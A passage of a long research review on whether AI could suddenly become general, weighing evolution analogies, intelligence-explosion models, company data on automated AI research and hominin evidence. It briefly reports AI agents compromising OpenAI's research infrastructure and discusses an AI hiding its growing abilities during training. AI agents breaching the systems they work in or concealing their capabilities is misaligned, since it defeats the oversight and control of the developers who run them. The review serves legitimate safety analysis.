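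Christiano argues that a chimpanzee leaves more offspring by finding food, avoiding injury and getting on with its group, and that designing tools, doing science and building up a culture matter little. Natural selection may therefore have left simple improvements in the abilities needed for tools, science and culture unused for a very long time. Once the circumstances of human ancestors made those abilities valuable, selection could favour them strongly, and they could improve fast.

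He also argues that natural selection has two limits. It can't favour skills for the benefits they will bring an animal's distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little by teaching others even when the group gains a lot. A species' dominance of the planet is therefore a side effect of selection for something else.

Christiano expects steady progress in whatever a process selects for, and allows for sudden changes in everything else. If breeders select greyhounds only for speed, for example, the dogs' speed will tend to rise a little each generation. Their temperament may change abruptly, because a fast but nervous dog can father hundreds of puppies before breeders pay attention to temperament. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve fairly steadily. If generality makes a system more useful, developers will accept a slower or more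 expensive system to get it, and weak general systems will appear before strong ones.

This argument could hold even if Pope's is wrong. If developers do discover a large waste in how they use computing power, Christiano would still expect them to have been looking for it and to have eliminated part of it early.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, he says that Yudkowsky applies the comparison with primates poorly, and that hard thresholds are even less plausible than Yudkowsky's predictions about the speed of takeoff. Developers keep training their systems as they gradually improve, so he sees no step at which methods that worked on a weak system must suddenly work on a far stronger one. He also doubts that an AI could hide its growing abilities for long, because training rewards impressive results. He expects that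 before an AI can design advanced nanotechnology, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive.

Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely do both across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully, he thinks the method might not fail until far beyond that range.

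Christiano says he states most of these disagreements without argument. They are an experienced researcher's judgements, and the arguments for them have to come from the 2018 essay. They are also not reassuring, because in the same reply he expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognizably in years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes only months.

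### Would developers overlook less?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo wrote that the 2018 argument assumes both that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture and that AI developers won't overlook comparably simple changes. He gave these claims rough probabilities of 50 and 30 percent respectively, so the chance that both are true is 15 percent if they are independent. He warned that the questions are hard to state precisely.

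Ngo's doubts about the first come partly from research on how skills spread. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for ten people on average, including the person who started it. At 95 percent it lasts for twenty, and at 99 percent for a hundred. The average is 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct copy, and the same formula applies to fissions in a nuclear pile below the critical point. Small, steady gains in memory or social understanding could therefore quickly make culture far more useful, even if natural selection was favouring each gain.

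This also helps with the puzzle about chimpanzees in Pope's estimate, because animals can have some culture and gain little from it if they lose skills before anyone can improve them. But then the human jump came from crossing a threshold in accuracy, so explaining the jump by culture would not rule out a role for thresholds.

The second condition looks even more doubtful. Ngo suspects that researchers who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it would help chimpanzees. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose only the training task and leave the rest to gradient descent. OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to be useful but trained it to predict text, hoping that other skills would follow, so its usefulness was partly a side effect there too.

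Christiano had anticipated this. He accepted that a single training run can show sudden changes, but said that nothing similar happens to the field as a whole. Ngo also conceded that an uneven AI can still be valuable because people can do the parts of a job it does badly, while an animal in the wild has to manage everything itself. Overall, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

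Yudkowsky had a more basic objection. In September 2021 he went through the essay section by section in a chat published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He said that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Nobody could build a nuclear plant by evolving separate instincts for physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Natural selection favored chipping flint and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brain could also handle those fields. Since few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, he concluded that a small change to the right design can make a mind capable in many fields at once. That would be a fact about possible minds, whatever process found them.

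He granted that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for generality. But he objected that Christiano had shown only that circumstances differ, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress. Christiano did defend the assumption by arguing that people keep working on whatever they want from a technology. But Christiano needed to show that the path to general ability has useful intermediate steps, and developers' effort can't guarantee that.

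Pope's account, published later, challenges an earlier step in Yudkowsky's inference. If culture opened those many fields, the small genetic change only gave humans access to culture, and it is weaker evidence of what a redesigned mind could do alone.

### Mowshowitz's reply to Pope

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy awarded Pope's post first prize in its contest on views about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, then answered the post at length. He accepted some of Pope's distinctions between evolution and AI training but rejected the conclusion that evolution provides no evidence.

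He thought Pope's standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, because causes always differ in some respect. He also imagined a history in which humans gradually reached their present abilities over millions of years and still consciously tried above all to pass on their genes. Everyone would count that as a reason to worry less about AI, he argued, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry more.

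Mowshowitz also found Pope's three conditions much too strict. A learner can be dangerous even if no one created it deliberately. It has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, but not a billion times better. It can also be dangerous while the outer process supervises it, if that supervision is too weak. Natural selection does act on culture, since a religious community whose members have no children can't grow through births, but this hasn't kept human culture aimed at reproduction.

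The conditions describe an exact repeat of the human case, and Pope presented them that way. A jump one ten-thousandth as large, caused by removing some other bottleneck, could still be a tenfold gain. Mowshowitz is right that showing the conditions to be absurd does little to rule out a smaller jump like this.

He also argued from Pope's own account of human generality that if people became general through teaching and accumulated knowledge, AIs that receive both should become more general too. This is a good argument for generality but a weaker one for suddenness, because a language model receives most of the written record during training, while early humans had to build up their knowledge from almost nothing.

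### One reason or all of them

Mowshowitz's imagined history shows that the human jump is evidence, but not how strong it is. Christiano's essay contains a way to put an upper limit on its strength. Suppose that, before anyone looked at the human case, there was a 20 percent chance that some ordinary cause would have produced the jump whether or not general intelligence tends to arrive suddenly. Then a jump was at least 20 percent likely even without such a tendency, so observing one can multiply the odds of the tendency by at most 1 ÷ 0.20, or five.

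Yudkowsky replied that theories invented to explain away an awkward fact often deserve a low prior probability. If Pope's explanation had a probability of 2 percent, the evidence could multiply the odds by as much as fifty. But his explanation deserves a much higher probability, because culture clearly accumulates faster than genes change. If there was an 80 percent chance that culture alone was enough, the evidence could multiply the odds by at most 1.25, which would raise a 50 percent estimate to about 56 percent. Only someone certain of Pope's explanation should ignore the evidence entirely.

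Few people should be that certain. Jan Kulveit objects in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that a trait unusual in modern humans need not have caused their rise. A reader of Pope's post also objected that humans seem to have had a second jump, when farming societies became far more capable than other human groups. The start of cultural transmission can't explain that jump by itself. Pope could answer that culture speeds its own growth, as larger populations produce more ideas and preserve more of them. But feedback loops like that are among the reasons for expecting sudden change in AI.

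Pope's argument therefore removes most of the support that the size of the human jump gave to the idea that such jumps are a general tendency. AI could still jump if an overhang had a different missing piece, or if a system began to learn from its own discoveries, whether or not AI training resembles evolution. But humans are the only known case in which broad ability rose so far so quickly. If culture accounts for most of that rise, people who predict a sharp left turn need evidence from AI itself that a comparably important bottleneck remains.

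## The rival view: a jump would come from automated AI research

Pope dismisses the evidence from evolution, but he still thinks AI could advance very quickly once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. On this view, AI systems gradually take over an AI company's ordinary work of writing code, running experiments and training the next model. Progress speeds up as they do, without any system having to cross a special level of generality.

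Pope expects progress to turn sharply upward at about the time when AI systems begin to contribute more to AI research than humans do. Suppose a company's researchers produce 100 units of progress a month, while its AI systems start at 1 unit a month and double their output every three months. The monthly total is only 116 after a year, but it reaches 228 after 21 months and 1,124 after 30 months. The AI contribution grows at the same rate throughout, but it stays smaller than the human one until late in the second year.

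In his other feedback loop, an AI gathers its own training data, for instance from rapid biological experiments. He expects either loop to produce a less general rise in ability than the human one, since an AI that gathers biological data gets better at biology, and there is no reason for it to improve suddenly at law. In 2023, he thought developers could already run experiments to find out how dangerous each loop is, because AI systems were doing a little of both. Such experiments are less helpful if the loop speeds up so much that researchers can't study one generation of systems before the next arrives.

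### Many workers in place of one mind

A seed AI understands its own program and rewrites it. In automated AI research, thousands of copies of a trained model do the work that human researchers do now. One group of copies might try fifty ways of setting the learning rate on small networks, and the best method goes into the next large training run. This improves the model's successor but leaves the model itself unchanged, and neither needs to understand its own weights.

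Automated AI research removes the difficulty that made the original seed AI implausible for neural networks. It also weakens Hanson's objection that better tools need the small insights of a large community, because a company that can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher has such a community on its own computers.

People also have more chances to interrupt the loop, since somebody has to approve the experiments and the training run and decide whether to use the result. In July 2026, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and then restored it under tighter restrictions. In August it restricted work on its Astra model further, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.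 A company can therefore hold back its most capable system without slowing its research much.

### A model of a software intelligence explosion

The most detailed forecast is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Houlden start from the day a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume the company's supply of chips stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software, which includes better algorithms, better data and better ways of using a trained model.

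The company now has 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software improves only 8 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and share the same chips. These figures imply that each doubling of labour speeds up research by about 24 percent.

When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as much AI labour, but further improvements are harder to find. The balance between these effects is called r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. r is estimated to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

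They assume that the efficiency of AI development has recently risen about tenfold a year, half of it through software, so a thousandfold gain, or roughly ten doublings, equals three years of recent progress. The table shows how long that gain would take with the median initial speed-up and no limit on how good software can get.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
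|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | takes 5 percent longer | about 350 days |
| 1 | takes the same time | about 275 days |
| 1.2 | takes 3 percent less time | about 235 days |

Three years of progress fit into one year in every row, including the one in which the feedback is dying out. If the initial speed-up were twofold, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, and nothing else changed, each time would be four times as long and none would fit. The result therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up from the arrival of a huge workforce, and less on whether the feedback then sustains itself. They estimated that speed-up from surveys of AI researchers, lists of things the new workforce could do, and a simple economic formula, so it is partly a guess.

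Their full model also includes a ceiling, because software can't improve forever. They guess that it lies between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point. After simulating many combinations of values, they gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. These figures apply only if full automation arrives and no company pauses to check what its AIs are doing. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

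*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 with a research supplement by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasts faster progress. Its median forecast puts eight months between an AI that outperforms people at coding and a superintelligent AI researcher, then five more months until AI is superintelligent in every cognitive field. Davidson and Houlden very roughly equate this to ten years of progress in thirteen months, and their model gives about a 20 percent chance of faster progress. Yudkowsky was less cautious than Davidson and Houlden, and his 2013 report allowed for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

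Two assumptions could make their model overestimate the speed of progress. The first is that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, though with diminishing effect. If most research consists of waiting for experiments to finish, 900 times as many researchers would mostly queue for the same machines. The second is that better algorithms still help when the supply of chips is fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improve about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new algorithms work well only in ever larger training runs, progress would stall without more computing power. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were building larger models, and may find different ones if the supply of chips stops growing.

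Forecasts like these are compatible with Toby Ord's analysis for Forethought. Ord rules out infinite growth if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, but he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and stays finite, and a thousandfold gain in nine months requires no more than that.

### What the companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

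The ratio measures running time, not results. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

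Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term recursive self-improvement only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point. Its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

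Its experiments are more informative because they have a fixed standard. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. This kind of task suits AI best, because the AI can time the code and see immediately whether a change helped.

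Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open research question of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

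Anthropic says AI is still much worse than people at choosing which question to research. In its one test of judgement, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, and another copy of Claude judged the proposals.

The slowest part of the work also limits the speed of the whole. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. If AI does 80 percent of a job ten times as fast and people do the other 20 percent at the old speed, the job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI took no time, the job would go only five times as fast.

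OpenAI expects the same pattern in its research. As agents take over more tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time and hold back progress, and the supply of computing power may matter more as other limits ease. Anthropic argues that AI would keep speeding up the company's research even if Claude never learned to choose good questions, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It doesn't think full recursive self-improvement is inevitable, but warns that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

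All of these figures come from companies with an interest in how they look, and outsiders can't check most of them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as patchy and mostly disclosed voluntarily. CSET considers it insufficient for forecasting, and thinks it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance.

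### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Nearly every technology helps to improve itself a little, so evidence of feedback isn't evidence of an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee it.

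They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that a given percentage increase in effort brings an equal percentage increase in efficiency.
- A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.
- To complete the loop, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

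To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

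The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports their conclusion. But the gain per point could have risen recently, and an average would not show it. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10 percent in total, and the last eight had supplied the rest, each of the later points would have been worth more than 17 percent. The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that efficiency across the whole process of building a model rises tenfold a year. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent observed. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold recently, as companies used more chips to run coding agents, which would raise the threshold again.

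Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, work at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. In a research note, METR (2026) called the calculation very loose and a first draft. The two also wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for identifying what companies should measure, which is how much more research gets done when a slightly better model replaces the last one.

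*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a related model with a multiplication factor like the one in a nuclear reactor. The factor compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the factor is above 1, small improvements build on one another from one model to the next. It doesn't have to pass 1 at any particular level of ability. A company could double its staff and progress faster without passing 1, while another could pass it with a weaker model by removing a delay in how improvements reach the next model. This threshold is in the research process, whereas Soares's is in the mind of a single system.

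### How the two explanations combine

AI research could speed up without making AI more general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think the narrow kind is more likely to speed up first, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster but can't easily check a business strategy. The result could be an AI that is superhuman at mathematics and code but ordinary at much else.

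Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. However much AI improves the first process, the run will still need at least half as much computing power as before.

The same paper describes how a narrow system could still become a broad one. While trying to improve its test scores, the system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its own weights as it works. That would be close to Byrnes's autonomous learner, and the sharp left turn would then be a case of sudden generality caused by automated research.

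Automated research could also carry AI over a threshold without discovering anything that new. If reaching the generality threshold required a thousandfold gain in efficiency, AI would get there in about three years at the recent pace, but in about nine months at the pace in the table's middle row. Developers would then have far less time to study the systems just below the threshold. A system past the threshold would presumably also be better at research, which would shorten the next step.

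Soares set recursive self-improvement aside in 2022 to show that his argument didn't need it. Four years later, AI companies publish measurements of it and set dates for its next stage, while no company has reported a system that became general all at once. Current evidence therefore favours automated research as the source of a jump, but mainly because its early stages are visible, whereas a system might cross Soares's threshold, if it exists, without any earlier sign.

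## What human evolution shows about sudden generality

The belief that an AI can suddenly become general still rests largely on the example of human evolution. Since Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees in 2008, biologists and archaeologists have learned more about how many neurons a human brain has, how quickly brains grew, and how long people with modern-sized brains lived before they farmed or built machines.

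### A larger primate brain

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) uses earlier measurements to give an average brain volume of 405 ml for chimpanzees and about 1,330 ml for people today. The earliest known hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) lived about seven million years ago and had brains of roughly 360 ml.

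Brain volume is a rough measure, because some brains pack their neurons more tightly than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues turned brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

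Herculano-Houzel's group also found that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and that the usual share of those neurons is in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of the processing for language and planning. The group's 2014 paper, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, concludes that the human brain is remarkable among primates only for its total number of neurons. It suggests that human ancestors may have escaped an energy limit that kept other apes' brains from growing. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people run on a larger, slightly upgraded version of the same hardware.

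A larger brain does not always mean more ability, however. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain holds 257 billion neurons, but that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves fewer than 6 billion in the cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a person's.

The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it is the average of four men's brains. So small a sample shows only that the average for men probably lies between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. People may therefore have about two to three and a half times as many neurons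 as chimpanzees. A true average near the bottom of that range would also weaken the finding that the human brain fits the primate pattern.

The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports few differences in kind between human brains and those of other primates. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which people need for language, have counterparts in other primates.

The clearest differences are in the brain's wiring. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) uses scans of 30 people, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques to compare where in the cortex 18 bundles of nerve fibres shared by all three species end. One bundle, the arcuate fascicle, reaches far into the middle of the temporal lobe in people but not in the other two species. Its frontal end has some connections in chimpanzees and none in macaques, so it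 probably lengthened in stages. The areas with uniquely human wiring tend to be active when people use language or think about other people.

Bryant and colleagues found most of the uniquely human wiring outside the prefrontal cortex, which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the few human upgrades. A link between a brain area and a skill doesn't prove that the wiring caused the skill. Still, one would expect these changes if the human advantage came largely from learning from one another.

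### Whether brains grew in jumps

Specialists disagree about how smoothly hominin brains grew. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 fossil specimens, repeating every calculation a thousand times with different possible dates, body weights and family trees. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones, and that the appearance of a new species did not by itself bring a burst of growth.

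Tattersall and colleagues think hominin brain size rose in sudden increases separated by long pauses. They find no consistent growth in Africa from about 2 million to 900,000 years ago, and then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears with an average brain volume of 1,227 ml. The dispute depends partly on which fossils belong to which species, and Tattersall and colleagues think their field recognizes too few species. Püschel's group tried several alternative classifications and got much the same result, so the gradual account is better supported.

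Neither account includes a sudden jump from an ape's brain to a human one. In Africa, brain size grew from about 825 ml in the *Homo ergaster* skulls of northern Kenya to 1,227 ml over roughly a million years. If there was a threshold inside the brain, hominins crossed it through steady growth, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, and the fossils don't show where it was.

### Three hundred thousand years before the steam engine

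The tool dates in the table come mainly from Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, and the brain volumes from Tattersall and colleagues.

| Time | What appears in the record | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | First known stone tools, in Kenya | About 450 ml |
| 1.75 million years ago | Hand-axes | About 825 ml |
| 600,000 years ago | Signs of techniques that built up over generations | About 1,230 ml |
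| 300,000 years ago | Middle Stone Age tools; first *Homo sapiens* | About 1,400 ml (two skulls from Morocco) |
| 100,000 years ago | Symbolic behaviour | About 1,500 ml |
| 12,000 years ago to today | Farming, then cities, then industry in the last 250 years or so | About 1,330 ml (people today) |

The first stone tools came before large brains. Tattersall and colleagues find it puzzling that brain growth did not follow among the small-brained hominins who probably made them. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until perhaps 50,000 years ago, had a brain of some 430 ml but made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

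Large brains came long before advanced technology. *Homo sapiens* spent about 96 percent of its existence without farming and has had industry for roughly the last 0.1 percent. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who lived alongside them, but died out some 40,000 years ago without ever farming. Human brains have since become about 11 percent smaller, so people gained most of their power over the world while their brains were shrinking.

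Some of the delay may only reflect missing evidence. Wood, hides and cord rot, and Key warns that early sites very rarely show how long or how widely people used a technique. He estimates statistically that hominins were flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, well before the date of the oldest known tools. But decay is very unlikely to have hidden 200,000 years of farms and cities.

The brain may also have kept changing without growing. A commenter under Jan Kulveit's essay *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* suggested that early *Homo sapiens* was only slightly cleverer than its neighbours, and that natural selection needed some 250,000 years to organize the larger brain well. We can learn little about this from skulls. But the commenter also noted that farming began independently in six places, among peoples whose ancestors had spread out of Africa from about 55,000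 years ago. The same genetic change is unlikely to have occurred separately in all of them just before they began to plant crops, so at least the last 40,000 years of the delay probably had other causes, such as climate, the number of people, and how much they already knew.

People who expect a sharp left turn see the delay as a warning that a mind can have most of what it needs and still look unimpressive. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting for obvious signs to watching early hominins make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon. They write that it took millions of years to get halfway and two days to go the rest of the way.

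But the delay also weakens their use of the human case. Someone born 100,000 years ago may have had a mind as general as an astronaut's but could not have built a plough. If so, general intelligence did not enable her to work out physics and engineering by herself in one lifetime. This favours Pope's view that most of what people can do comes from accumulated knowledge.

The critics can therefore use the delay to argue that a general mind needs a lot of help to become powerful, but they can't use it to predict a similar delay in AI, because AI starts with the written record.

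### Learning from others

If the human advantage lies in learning from other people, it should appear early in childhood. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests, some about the physical world and others about the social one, to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and orangutans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. Herrmann's group concluded that the results did not support the idea that people simply have more general intelligence.

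The children had years of brain growth ahead of them, so the experiment shows that the social advantage comes first, but it can't show that adults lack a general advantage. There is also some reason to doubt how finely the tests measure ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Either apes are no better than monkeys at these skills, or the tests don't detect the difference.

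Archaeologists look for evidence of the same advantage in how difficult tools are to make. Culture is cumulative when each generation adds to what it learned, until nobody could invent the whole technique alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* reports that in experiments, people today found many of the later hand-axes and stone-tipped tools difficult or impossible to master by trial and error or by watching someone else. It estimates that cumulative culture first appeared between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. In other experiments that Key describes, teaching helped people pass on the skill of making stone tools, especially when the teacher could talk.

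It is harder to say whether other animals can learn from others what they could not invent. Kulveit points out that people have taught apes sign language, which no group of apes has invented for itself, so apes can learn more than they discover. But their teachers were human, and for skills to accumulate, an animal must also pass on what it learns accurately enough for a later animal to improve it.

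### Kulveit's objection to Pope

Pope argued that humans jumped ahead when they stopped losing what each generation had learned. Kulveit calls this account of evolution something between speculative and wrong. Animals pass things on in many ways besides their genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams for the next generation. Since this is so useful and common, he finds it surprising that humans could still have made a huge gain from it. He also notes that about 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make it, which he sees as plenty of capacity for learning by imitation.

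Some of these examples are weak. A beaver's dam shelters its young without teaching them to build one, and a neuron that responds to a familiar movement doesn't show that a monkey can learn a new one by watching. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, answered that without symbolic language none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that this helps his case, because language resembles new software more than additional data. An old telephone line carries far more information over the same wire once there is a modem at each end, and an improvement of that kind can come suddenly.

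Stone tools are better evidence for his objection than his animal examples. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between the dated African sites of the Oldowan, the early tradition of simple sharp flakes, long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill and had to reinvent it. If they never lost it, small-brained hominins passed on a craft for a very long time. The first Oldowan tools, from about 2.9 million years ago, came 2.3 million years before the signs of cumulative culture some 600,000 years ago, so passing on knowledge was evidently not enough to start a rapid rise.

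Pope could reasonably say that what these hominins passed on was too little or too narrow to count. But he would then have to explain what made the amount grow, and the explanation might be a threshold after all.

Kulveit himself suggests that culture began a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the useful ones outlive the people who had them. This search started when the average idea reached more than one new brain, and it soon found advantages that genetic evolution had not found, such as fire and trade. He is not confident of this either, and his main point is that Pope's argument requires an understanding of the human jump that people don't have. He thinks modern people are a poor guide to what caused the jump because they have evolved alongside culture for some ten thousand generations.

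Proposed dates for the origin of language are as much as 1.7 million years apart, so naming language as the human threshold doesn't settle when that threshold was crossed. Key suggests that hand-axes may have required language, which would put some form of it at about 1.8 million years ago, though he also links complex language to the tools of 600,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues think people whose brains were already capable of language invented it around 100,000 years ago.

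### The limits of one case

All of this evidence comes from a single event, the appearance of general intelligence on Earth. Whether general intelligence appears on half of all planets with ape-like animals or on one in a million, everyone who asks how easily it appears lives on a planet where it did. They therefore can't infer the answer from its appearance on their own planet.

Observers would exist whether their ancestors had advanced quickly or slowly, so the speed of the human rise is real evidence, though only from one case. That speed is easy to exaggerate because the species between chimpanzees and people are extinct. Several kinds of hominin usually lived at the same time until *Homo sapiens* outcompeted the rest. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals had survived, a comparison of living species would show a series of steps where it now shows one wide gap.

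Another reason the human case appeals to people who expect a sharp left turn is that the outer optimizer, natural selection, stayed the same. It worked on hominins as it works on beetles, and the result was still extraordinary. But what it favoured changed, partly because of what hominins did. Key describes a possible loop in which better tools brought better food, which could feed a larger brain, which could handle more complex hunting and tools. Püschel's group thinks the accelerating growth of brains fits a similar feedback between brains and culture, language or social life.

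Soares is right that hominins did not set out to redesign their own minds. But if the feedback loop was real, their inventions helped reshape their descendants' brains, which makes human evolution a less clear example of generality without self-improvement than he suggests. The loop was also very slow. AI developers change the training process itself every few months, which natural selection never did, and human evolution provides no example of what happens as a result.

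### At which level the threshold lies

A threshold could lie in a single brain, in how a group teaches its members, or in a whole population, and these are easy to confuse because each affects the others. Suppose someone who knows a useful technique meets 20 people who might learn it, each with a 4 percent chance of doing so. On average she passes it to 0.8 people, and the technique eventually dies out. If better brains or better teaching raise the chance to 6 percent, she passes it to 1.2 people and it spreads. It also spreads if the chance stays at 4 percent and she meets 30 people, so a population can change abruptly without any individual becoming cleverer.

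The evidence for a sharp threshold in individual brains is weak. Brains grew gradually or in moderate steps, the differences in wiring look like extensions of older connections, and humans had modern-sized brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they did anything that would have alarmed an outside observer. Some change in individuals was still necessary, since chimpanzees would not have developed farming however many of them there were.

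The case is stronger for a threshold in how groups kept and improved their knowledge. Techniques that no one could easily reinvent appear after more than two million years of simpler ones, but the dates are too uncertain to tell whether the change took a few generations or several hundred thousand years.

The most recent change was the fastest and is the clearest, and it happened at the level of populations. Farming and industry transformed human life while brains were shrinking, so population growth and accumulated knowledge must account for most of the change. A commenter on Kulveit's essay claimed that technology has advanced roughly in proportion to world population, which would fit this explanation, but gave no data.

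The suggestion that a network three or four times larger might cross the human threshold is therefore based on a number from the level with the weakest evidence. The closest AI equivalent to what changed for humans would be many systems that keep what each of them learns, pass it on accurately and build on it. Developers could create such systems without making any single model larger.

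## What scaling curves and benchmarks show about sudden jumps

AI developers' records are a better place to look for sudden jumps in ability than human evolution, which happened once and left few measurements. Developers have enlarged their models many times and tested each one.

### Why the loss is easy to predict

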